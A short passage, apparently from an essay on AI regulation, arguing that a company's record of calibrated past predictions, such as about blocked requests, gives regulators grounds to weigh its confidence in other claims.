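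A record of how a company's past predictions turned out would be most useful for judging claims about common failures. A company whose predictions about blocked requests are usually right may still be badly wrong about a rare catastrophe. But if only six in ten of the claims it made with 90% confidence held up, a regulator would have good reason to discount its confidence in all its other claims.
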